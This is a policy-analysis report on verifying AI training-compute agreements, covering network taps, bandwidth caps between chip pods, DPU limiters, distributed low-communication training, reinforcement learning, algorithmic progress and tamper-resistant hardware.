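Scale-up domains are getting larger, so more of the traffic stays on links that are hard to tap. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips with copper, and the company has announced a version with 576. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips. Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could take place entirely within one pod, in which case taps on the links between pods would record none of its gradients.

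How serious this is depends on the size of the run. The table shows how long a single domain would take to reach the two legal thresholds if each chip performed as well as the H100 in the earlier examples.

| Scale-up domain | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 72 chips | 11 years | 110 years |
| 576 chips | 1.4 years | 14 years |
| 9,000 chips | 32 days | 322 days |

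An operator could not hide a large run inside one 72-chip rack, even with chips several times faster than an H100. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 400 such racks of H100-class chips, and the gradients would have to travel between them. Cankaya suggests that a 576-chip rack could train what counts as a frontier model today, but that looks optimistic for the largest runs. If each chip were ten times as fast as an H100, the rack would reach the EU threshold in 50 days but would need 500 days to reach California's.

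TPU pods are unusually hard to tap. Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre and uses optical switches to arrange the connections. Those switches already use up much of the light that a link can lose and still work. A passive tap would also need extra parts to separate the two directions, and those parts would lose more light. Replacing the optics with ordinary ones would cancel the savings that led Google to choose this design.

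A verifier could rely more on edge and storage taps, which work the same way whatever the domain's size. For inference, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests drawing the monitored boundary around each pod of a few hundred chips and leaving the links inside it untapped. But a training run may span the whole cluster, so the verifier would have to either draw the boundary around all of it or tap the links that carry gradients and checkpoints.

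The same proposal includes an optional memory check that could expose a model hidden inside a rack. The verifier fills all the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces, which the machine must return within a strict time limit. If the operator has kept a secret model in memory, some of the random data won't fit, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take longer. The check would interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, or for hours if it included the drives. Nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

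### Precedents and prototypes

Stock exchanges have used similar equipment for years. Traders rent space for their computers next to the exchange's own, and a few billionths of a second can decide who gets a trade. Rules such as the EU's MiFID II require accurate records, and some traders have reasons to hide what they do. According to Cankaya, the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse has disclosed using dozens of FPGA devices to capture and precisely time-stamp all the traffic from these traders. Another commercial device records 100 gigabits a second with time stamps accurate to 100 trillionths of a second.

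These systems show that taps can capture every packet at the speeds used at the edge of a data centre, and that the records can be good enough for legal disputes. They are a weaker precedent for monitoring between states. An exchange owns the building, the network and the taps, and can read the captured data, whereas a foreign verifier would have to work in a building that the other side controls and would receive only hashes. An exchange also does not need to rerun the traders' calculations or sample hundreds of terabits a second.

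Researchers at Rice University have built another important part, a commercial network switch reprogrammed to remove hidden messages from the timing and headers of packets. Their system, NetWarden, assumes that a single party owns and trusts the switch. Cankaya and colleagues have designed an edge device that neither side would need to trust, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

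Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is running the closest thing to a complete test. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The reruns use DiFR, which checks inference by comparing a recorded answer with what the declared model should have produced, allowing for small rounding differences. The pilot should show whether taps and reruns work together on real equipment, but it cannot show whether random samples of gradients would expose a training run spread over hundreds of racks, because it only runs inference on one rack.

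## Can capped links allow inference but prevent large training?

An interconnect limit caps the bandwidth between groups of chips at a level high enough for users' prompts and the model's answers but too low for gradients. The verifier only has to make sure that the chips have no faster connection, whereas with a network tap it has to examine the data.

### From fixed sets to capped pods

In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small number of chips that have fast links to each other but cannot easily connect to other chips. A buyer could run models on one set but could not join hundreds of sets into a training cluster. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests using fixed sets, or chips with restricted bandwidth, to prevent unauthorised training on exported hardware.

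Manufacturers would have to build fixed sets from the start, so the idea wouldn't work for chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart adapted it for existing data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator would divide its chips into pods, keep the fast links inside each pod, and connect the pods through equipment that could be set to either an ordinary high speed, such as 400 gigabits a second, or about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors and cameras could check the setting without seeing any code, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than two years.

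Because the cap is in the network equipment, the parties could raise it if they later agreed that larger training runs were safe. But a government that left the agreement could restore its training cluster just as easily by putting the old equipment back.

A pod has to be large enough to run a big model efficiently but too small to train one on its own. In 2024, some of the best models fitted on around ten chips but ran more efficiently on larger groups, so Scher and Thiergart suggested pods of 128. At the speeds used in earlier examples, 128 H100s would need about six years to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To finish sooner, an operator would have to combine pods and send gradients over the capped links.

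### How low the cap has to be

Some proposals give the cap in megabits (Mb) and others in megabytes (MB). A byte is eight bits, so a cap of 1 Mb/s allows one-eighth as much data per second as a cap of 1 MB/s.

One full set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 is 1.34 terabytes. At 1 MB/s, sending it takes

1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 1.34 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 15.5 days

An ordinary run, which needs an exchange at every one of its thousands of steps, would complete about 23 steps a year.

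A cheating operator could use a method such as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups exchange their changes. Scher and Thiergart allowed for this when they chose their cap. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose gradients would normally need 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, and assumed that the operator could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. That reduces the traffic to 13.1 megabytes a second. A pod that only read prompts would need about 85 kilobytes a second. They suggested a cap of 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second, which leaves room for inference but makes even the low-communication run take about 100 times as long, so a run planned for 100 days would last about 27 years.

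The operator could also avoid exchanging gradients between pods by giving each pod different layers of one very large model. The pods would then pass on an intermediate result for each token, which might be a list of 5,000 16-bit numbers, or 80,000 bits. A 1 Mb/s link could carry

1,000,000 ÷ 80,000 = 12.5 tokens per second

Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at about 2.6 million.

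*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, sets the cap 1,000 times higher, at 1 gigabit (Gb) a second for a rack of 72 chips. This leaves room for the formatting around each message and for users who upload many images. Lucid compensates for the looser cap with two other restrictions. Each pod has only enough memory to run the largest permitted model, and a router sends every incoming message to a random pod, so a pod that holds some of a model's layers cannot easily reach the pod that holds the next ones.

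Lucid considers a model with 60 trillion weights, which it takes to be ten times the size of today's largest. The data needed to train it would fill the main memory of at least 36 pods. Lucid estimates that training it under these restrictions would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. An AI model produced the calculation, and Lucid has not yet built the system or tested it against attack. This multiple could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which pods each router served, so an auditor would have to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

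The protection is much weaker for a smaller model. The last column of the table below estimates how much more slowly DiLoCo would train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 if each group could hold a whole copy of it and exchanged uncompressed changes every 500 steps. At ten seconds a step, the groups would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges.

| Proposal | Chips in a group | Cap in each direction | Same cap in bytes | Time to send 1.34 TB | Slowdown of DiLoCo |
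|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 Mb/s | 125 kB/s | 124 days | About 2,100 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin (small test) | 2 | 8 Mb/s | 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | About 270 times |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1 Gb/s | 125 MB/s | 3 hours | About 2 times |

These slowdowns assume the chips keep computing while data cross the link. Lucid's random router would not help much, because every pod needs the same averaged changes. Lucid says its estimate covers only models too large for the pods, but it also claims that the cap would prevent smaller runs from spreading efficiently over many pods. A twofold slowdown, or even a fivefold one if the chips had to wait for the data, does not support that claim.

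Compression would weaken the middle cap too. If the operator could shrink each exchange a hundredfold, the slowdown at 1 MB/s would fall from 270-fold to about threefold. Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works for training a model of this size from scratch, but the possibility is a good reason to set the cap as low as inference allows.

The cap can also be too low for inference. The 72 chips in the earlier DeepSeek example would exceed a cap of 1 MB/s, with up to 1.4 MB/s of compressed text. Lucid Computing estimates that 72 newer chips serving a larger model could take in 5–6 MB/s of text, including formatting, or 30–60 MB/s if users uploaded many images. The operator could remove the formatting before it reached the pod, but a verifier would still have to set the cap according to the size of the group and the kind of work.

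### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the approach in July 2026 on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server sent network counter readings to a database, which stored a sample every 15 seconds. The researchers then compared five-minute averages.

| Work | Model | Traffic between servers |
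|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text generation | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Image generation | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Video generation | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, with long quiet periods |

Of the two models in the ordinary training runs, Llama 3.1 8B uses all its weights for every token, while Mixtral 3.7B uses only some of them. Both runs were fine-tuning, but each updated all the weights, so the traffic resembled that of training from scratch. The software also split the weights among all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange weights as well as gradients. An operator trying to keep traffic low would not split the weights this way.

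Sarbakysh and Moskvin imitated such an operator by training Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo and having the servers exchange weight changes only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run because each exchange produced a spike far above anything in the inference tests.

They proposed two alarms, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Both would catch all the training in the test, but image generation came close to setting them off. The service produced one image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels every two seconds. If it had kept up its peak traffic of 700 kB/s, it would have sent 2.5 gigabytes in an hour and triggered the hourly alarm. Doubling the number of requests could have triggered the 1 MB/s alarm. Video generation was less likely to trigger either alarm because each video took much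 longer to compute.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting limits according to the type of inference and the number of requests. Under their proposal, the verifier starts with a default between 1 and 10 Mb/s, and the operator can negotiate a higher limit by showing that its inference needs one. The cap of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mb/s, is near the top of that range. Scher and Thiergart expect that a text-based cap might rule out image and video generation, and suggest allowing these only in certain pods with extra oversight. Their cap of 125 kB/s is less than a fifth of the image service's peak.

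### From four GPUs to a data centre

The models in the test were small, which matters more for the inference results than for the training results. DeepSeek-R1 has about 84 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, so each full exchange of its gradients would be about 84 times larger, and therefore easier to notice. But inference could produce much more traffic in a real service than it did in the test. Llama 2 70B fitted inside one server, whereas operators often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in many servers. The cap would then have to surround all the servers holding the model. Production systems may also move saved intermediate results between these groups of servers to avoid processing the same prompt twice, which the test did not include.

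A more serious weakness is that the monitor was software running on the operator's own servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable", since whoever controls the server can change the readings. The operator would have to prove that it had not altered the readings and that the monitor covered every link between servers. The prototype monitored only the main Ethernet connection and the links inside each server, not the management networks that engineers use to control machines remotely.

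A capped link makes loading a model slow even for an honest operator. Llama 2 70B is about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so loading it over a 1 MB/s link would take more than a day and a half. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap, loading the larger Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They suggest switching to the fast setting perhaps once every 48 hours.

An operator could try to exchange gradients whenever the fast setting was on. But at Llama's normal pace of 6.2 seconds a step, each pod would have to train alone for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the test. The equipment could also prevent these exchanges by raising the speed only for incoming data, because loading a model requires traffic in only one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest another option, in which the operator first puts the weights on a server that the verifier trusts, which would send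 them to the chips only after confirming that they belonged to a permitted model.

A cap on links between groups does not limit training that fits inside one group, just as a tap between pods does not detect training inside one pod. Such training includes small models and fine-tuning, and larger runs as scale-up domains grow. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes the Helios rack, in which 72 GPUs exchange up to 260 terabytes a second over their own links. A cap on the rack's outside connection would not slow that traffic.

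### Moving the limit off the server

In 2026, Amodo built a prototype bandwidth limiter that does not depend on software running on the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it restricts the bandwidth of each tray (a server module that slides into a rack) using data processing units (DPUs). A DPU is a programmable network processor with its own memory, placed between the network connection and the server's main processor. DPUs already handle other networking tasks. For example, NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs can route traffic using software on their own cores, according to the company's *Networking Solutions*.

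Using a DPU removes two weaknesses of the software monitor. Software on the server can no longer raise the limit or falsify the readings, as long as the operator cannot reprogram the DPU. The DPU also restricts the traffic itself, so the operator cannot evade the limit by sending data between readings, as it could with a monitor that takes readings every 15 seconds.

Limiting traffic is also much easier for a DPU than fingerprinting it. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a BlueField-3 meant to hash all the data on a 400-gigabit link reached only about 162 gigabits a second, because every packet had to go into the DPU's memory and back out. A limiter only has to count bytes and hold packets back, whatever they contain.

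The DPU belongs to the operator, so the verifier needs some assurance that it runs the agreed software. It also covers only the traffic that passes through it, so the chips in a rack like Helios could keep exchanging gradients over their own links even if every tray had a DPU. The operator might also add a hidden connection. Scher and Thiergart point out that researchers have trained models with a billion weights over links of 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone. They suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

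### An alarm or a hard cap

The same limit can either trigger an alarm or physically restrict the link. The alarm is easier to introduce. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple monitoring software in a couple of person-weeks, and a company could adopt it voluntarily. The software would not interrupt the company's work, and occasionally loading a model could count as an exception.

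But someone has to investigate each alarm, and the cause may be as unclear as that of a failed rerun. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement could collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. A hard cap partly avoids such disputes because it delays excess traffic whether it comes from a secret training run or a badly configured backup.

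A hard cap also blocks legitimate work. Developers could not run experiments across several pods, and scientists could not run a large weather simulation across them. The operator would need some uncapped chips for such work, and the verifier would have to monitor those in another way. Lucid Computing's version restricts inference too. A model that needed to search the web or run code would have to send a request to a system outside the pod and wait for the result to come back as a new prompt. Lucid considers this the greatest burden on developers.

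A hard cap alone can also allow slow transfers that an alarm would detect. The low-communication run in the four-GPU test sent about 100 gigabytes, which would take roughly 28 hours at 1 MB/s. A hard cap at that rate would have let this small run finish about a day late without raising an alert. But a link running constantly at 1 MB/s carries 3.6 gigabytes an hour, which would trigger an alarm set at 2 gigabytes an hour. It is probably best to combine a hard cap, to prevent sudden large exchanges, with an hourly alarm, to reveal slow ones. An operator that stayed below both limits would need about 28 days to send the gradients of DeepSeek-R1 once.

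### The price of measuring only volume

A limiter needs no access to prompts, answers, weights or training data, and the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. The verifier sees only how much data moved and when. This may still reveal something about the models in use, but much less than a tap that records the data would. Lucid Computing points out that a limiter also removes the need for exact reruns and for a cluster that both sides trust with the developer's weights.

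This privacy also prevents the verifier from telling which model the chips are running. A limiter could not distinguish a declared chatbot from a secret model that sent the same amount of text. By contrast, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a tap design in which the recorded evidence identifies each forward pass and links it to a particular time and machine.

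Traffic volume is also an unreliable sign of training when the method needs little communication from the start. With LoRA, the servers exchange gradients only for the small set of added weights. If LoRA added 0.1% as many weights as DeepSeek-R1 has, one exchange at 1 MB/s would take about 22 minutes, compared with 15.5 days for the full model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, which the cap is meant to allow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that limits may not work against either method and leave the question for further research.

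A verifier could recover some of the lost detail by adding a tap to the capped link. At 1 MB/s, the link would carry at most 86 gigabytes a day in each direction, which the operator could easily store in full. Hashing this traffic would need only a tiny fraction of the speed Amodo Design measured on its DPU. Lucid Computing presents its limiter as a first phase, with taps and reruns to follow once both sides trust the equipment.

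## Will large training stay detectable as methods change?

Interconnect limits work only if a dangerous model needs one large run on tightly connected chips. Most of the other designs depend on the same assumption. Taps between pods are meant to detect gradients, inspectors sample chips expecting a run to occupy thousands of them, and lawmakers define thresholds by the computation used to produce a single model. Ansari calls the assumption "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

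### Training with little communication

When K groups of chips use DiLoCo, they start from the same weights, w_old, and after H steps of separate training they hold different weights, w₁ to w_K. They then average their changes and apply the result to the shared copy:

w_new = w_old − α × [(w_old − w₁) + … + (w_old − w_K)] / K

If the step size α is 1, this averages the groups' weights. In practice developers add momentum, a running memory of earlier changes, which gives a much better model. Exchanging every H steps divides the total traffic by H, but each exchange is as large as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while the chips keep computing, so the traffic peaks shrink too. This matters for detection because the peaks revealed the DiLoCo run in the four-GPU test. An alarm on total volume would be more dependable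 than one on peaks.

In Google's newest version, the groups don't have to wait for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that merges fragments from whichever groups are ready. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method's average benchmark score was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

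Google developed this method of training in separate groups of chips for reliability. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with repeated failures, ordinary training spent 40% of its time on useful work, while training in 16 separate groups spent 86%. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. If the method spreads because it is more reliable, honest developers will use it too, and a verifier could not treat its use as a sign of cheating.

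Splitting a run into more groups makes it less efficient. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion weights. With eight groups, the loss (the measure of prediction error) was 3.9% higher than under ordinary training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two groups, the larger model did slightly better than under ordinary training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these results that going from one group to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a central run. This extrapolates a long way from eight groups,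 and the loss of efficiency seems to shrink as models grow, so the true figure could be quite different.

Covenant-72B is probably the largest completed run of this kind. Volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving as they liked (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data but dates from 2023.

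Claims about the "largest" run often refer to the number of weights, which is a poor measure of the amount of training. A 2025 system called DiLoCoX handled a model of 107 billion weights over links of 1 gigabit a second, according to Import AI (2025). In *Orion-100B*, Cruz claims the record for a model of 100 billion weights, but the developers stopped training it after about two days to save money. The table gives estimates of the computation in four runs, based on the 6 × N × D formula.

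| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% |

Covenant-72B is about a thousandth the size of the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates, but the gap is closing. Epoch AI finds that internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier training about fivefold. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold, because contributors would have to supply enough chips. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.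 Epoch AI does not expect internet training to reach the frontier this decade.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers from large companies that spread one run over several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites would be feasible, although developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" equipment to join chips in different buildings or regions. A verifier could hardly overlook a dozen such sites, but would have to combine the evidence from all of them to see that they were training one model.

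Low-communication training weakens interconnect limits more than it weakens the other designs, and it weakens looser caps the most. Covenant-72B is the first good test of how far communication can be compressed in real training. Its developers shrank each exchange more than 146-fold relative to 32-bit gradients and made one exchange every 30 steps. Relative to the 16-bit gradients that Scher and Thiergart started from, the total reduction is about 73 × 30, or 2,200-fold. Their cap of 1 megabit a second allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction. This strictest cap therefore still has some margin, at least for now, but Lucid Computing's cap, which is a thousand times higher, has none.

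Taps that sample traffic between pods would pick up fewer gradients. A building's overall power rhythm would probably blur too, because groups that don't wait for each other drift out of step. Snapshots and on-chip counters would lose little effectiveness, because each chip still does the same work on the same changing weights. The inspectors' reruns would need more detailed records, including which groups contributed to each merge.

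As training runs spread across several buildings, taps at the edge of each building become more useful, because the run's gradients have to pass them and a site that only ran a chatbot, as declared, would not produce such traffic. The verifier has to tap every site that might take part, and some of these could be small. A rule that exempts sites below a certain number of chips is therefore one of the first things this trend undermines.

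### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating an attempt is inference, which takes half as many operations as the backward pass that follows. Epoch AI notes that it still uses more chip time, because memory speed limits it. The chips generating attempts can also use weights a few updates old, so they don't need to be near the chips doing the training.

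INTELLECT-2 was the largest run of this kind over the internet when Epoch AI reviewed the field. It used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for training a model with 32 billion weights. Generating the attempts took four times as much computation as training the model on them, partly because the developers discarded attempts that taught the model nothing.

Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's figures for R1, released in January 2025, put it at around 5% of the chip time spent on pretraining, the initial training on text. Six months later xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, which suggests a share near half. Reinforcement learning has since become common enough that the main industry benchmark of training speed includes it, as Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training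 v6.1* reports. The share has clearly risen, though these sources don't give a reliable average for 2026.

A device that sorts chips into "training" and "inference" and adds up only the first group would undercount reinforcement learning, even if it classified every chip correctly. At INTELLECT-2's proportions, it would record a fifth of the computation. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would appear as 4 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, so the device would omit computation that the law includes.

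Interconnect limits lose less of their effectiveness than one might expect. The attempts are only text and fit easily under a cap, but the chips that write them need fresh weights every few updates, and for a large model these would take weeks to arrive under the stricter caps. Developers could exploit the exception for loading models, because a set of newly trained weights looks much like any other model. The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest would prevent this by passing on only permitted models, but it would not help if developers trained just a small set of added weights.

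Designs that compare the work with a declaration are more robust as training methods change. A tap on the storage network would record a stream of new weights, and a snapshot from a chip that only generates attempts for a model to learn from would still contain weights that no declared model accounts for. Receipts from guarantee processors would also cover the attempts. Rerunning the generation of attempts is easier than rerunning training, since researchers have already made inference exactly repeatable.

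For now, large-scale reinforcement learning takes place in ordinary clusters. Even Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, used a centralised cluster for that model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

### Experiments and synthetic data

The final training run uses a small part of the compute needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion, and that most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

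Many experiments use little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers who want to advance the frontier have to test them at scale, and those tests are easier to detect.

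Synthetic data also makes large training harder to detect. A developer can use an existing model to generate training material, which is also inference, and then train a better model on it with a shorter final run. Under the EU AI Act's recitals, the compute used to generate this data counts towards the model's training compute, but a power meter or classifier can't detect whether the text a chip generated was later used for training.

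The devices mostly still work when a developer runs many separate experiments, but a per-model threshold becomes less effective because each experiment is legal on its own. A system that requires operators to declare every job works better, since it can add up related jobs whatever their size. Receipts could also trace synthetic data, provided they stayed attached to the text.

Scher concludes that controls on compute alone would not affect progress in algorithms and data, and that an agreement to halt AI development would have to restrict some research too. He lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, and only five involve monitoring what declared chips do. Many of the others rely on people, such as whistleblowers, resident auditors and researchers who are interviewed.

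### Algorithmic progress

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is

years = log(10) ÷ log(g)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26 FLOP run with 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, this would take about 1.3 years.

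Nobody knows how fast the computation needed for a given performance is falling. A widely used 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues found that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Other estimates go up to about 6. The table starts from a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

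| Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

The last row is about the size of Covenant-72B. If the highest estimate were right and held for three years, volunteers on the internet could already assemble enough computation for what is now a very large run.

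Gains measured on the largest runs may, however, be less useful to someone trying to train a capable model on a few hundred chips. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training.

Of the four trends, this one affects the most designs, because it shrinks the training runs they are meant to detect. By Shavit's formula, finding a run a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many inspections. A capped pod of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months, so work that once required many pods could fit inside one. Neither the cap nor a tap between pods would affect it there. Smaller runs also need less power and fewer buildings.

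Snapshots, receipts and signed counts still record what each chip did, however small the run, but the verifier would have to cover many more chips and sort through many more legal jobs.

### Bigger runs and lower thresholds

The usual reply is that the largest training clusters keep growing. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio as gigawatt-scale. It already contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Meta plans to reach about a million, spread over several buildings, according to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta quer fazer 1 milhão* (2026). At the end of 2023, the company's largest clusters had about 24,000 each. Hardwareluxx puts another cluster, Colossus 2, at 550,000 chips. Developers use their efficiency gains to build better models, so the most capable model at any given time will probably come from a site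 too large to go unnoticed.

This reply is good if the aim is to monitor the leading developers but poor if the aim is to prevent a particular danger, because a model that can help design a weapon is still dangerous after a stronger one appears. Suppose the computation used in frontier runs grows fivefold a year and training efficiency improves threefold. After two years, the largest run would use 25 times as much computation as today's largest. Matching today's best model would take a ninth of the computation it takes now, or about 0.4% of that used in the largest run at that time.

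The reply also assumes that large runs remain legal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that without restrictions, large runs will probably take place in a few big data centres, but that a state breaking a ban would try to distribute its run and hide it. Under a treaty that capped training, the frontier would stop growing, and a violator would have a strong reason to accept the lower efficiency of distributed training because it is less visible.

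Lawmakers could instead lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. To match a threefold annual gain, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 after two years and 10^24 after four. A run at 10^24 FLOP would need only 290 H100s for 100 days, and the rule would then cover universities and small companies. In Europe, the pressure seems to be to raise the existing threshold, because so many models are reaching it. Lowering thresholds would work for a few years at best, until the runs were too small for the devices to find at a tolerable cost.

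Redefining the threshold is more promising. A rule could count all the computation that contributes to a model, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The receipts would support this if they were built. The rule could instead require operators to declare every job above a modest size, so that the verifier looks for undeclared jobs rather than large ones. Or it could depend on what the finished model can do, and use compute only to decide which models to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that future agreements may have to focus on inference or post-training.

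An agreement could also try to keep its threshold useful for longer by restricting research. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold efficiency gain would take at least 21 years instead of two. Restricting research may be unreliable, though, because Google and others have already published the low-communication methods, and AI systems may soon do much of the research. Scher expects such systems to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers.

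## Can both sides trust the device?

Better rules would achieve little if an operator could falsify what the devices record. The operator keeps the device in its own building, perhaps for years, and may be able to alter it or swap it for a copy. The device also puts the operator at risk, because it sits next to some of the most valuable software in the country, and a foreign government could use it to steal model weights, read customers' messages or shut the machines down. The operator and the verifier may therefore each distrust a device built by the other.

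### Why a signed report is not enough

Signed firmware and attestation are the most basic defences, and they stop an operator who can change only the software. But an operator with physical access to the chip can attack the hardware that does the checking. According to Shavit, hardware security specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access is enough to undermine both defences. For example, an attacker might work out the private key from physical signals the chip gives off as it runs, and then sign false reports. The signatures would be valid, so the verifier could not tell these reports from real ones. Shavit thinks remote reports might deter most operators, but not a state with the skill and time for such an attack, which is why his design includes physical inspections.

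Another weakness of attestation between rival states is that it relies on trust in the chip's manufacturer, as Bellemare points out in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024). Bellemare also finds that current trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected parts of a processor that confidential computing uses, are not secure against physical attacks. Shavit raises the possibility that a chip maker and an operator could together create firmware with a hidden way to switch off the snapshots. Because the maker would sign this firmware, it would pass every signature check.

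Hardware security features have a mixed record, as Baker and colleagues show. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in confidential computing and related features, including both its own and AMD's. Some products have improved, and publicly known methods no longer break the protections of an up-to-date iPhone. But makers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

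### Enclosures, cameras and inspections

Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves lasting damage that an inspector can see later. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect an attack and trigger an immediate response. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design for guarantee processors in which the response erases the chip's secrets, including the private key it needs to sign reports. The response can also blow many microscopic fuses, which makes the AI chip permanently useless.

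The sensors need power even when the machine is off, usually from a battery, or an attacker could wait until then to tamper with the device. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a physical unclonable function, which protects the device even when it has no power. The device measures fine physical details of its own enclosure and calculates a secret key from them. If someone drills a hole, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key.

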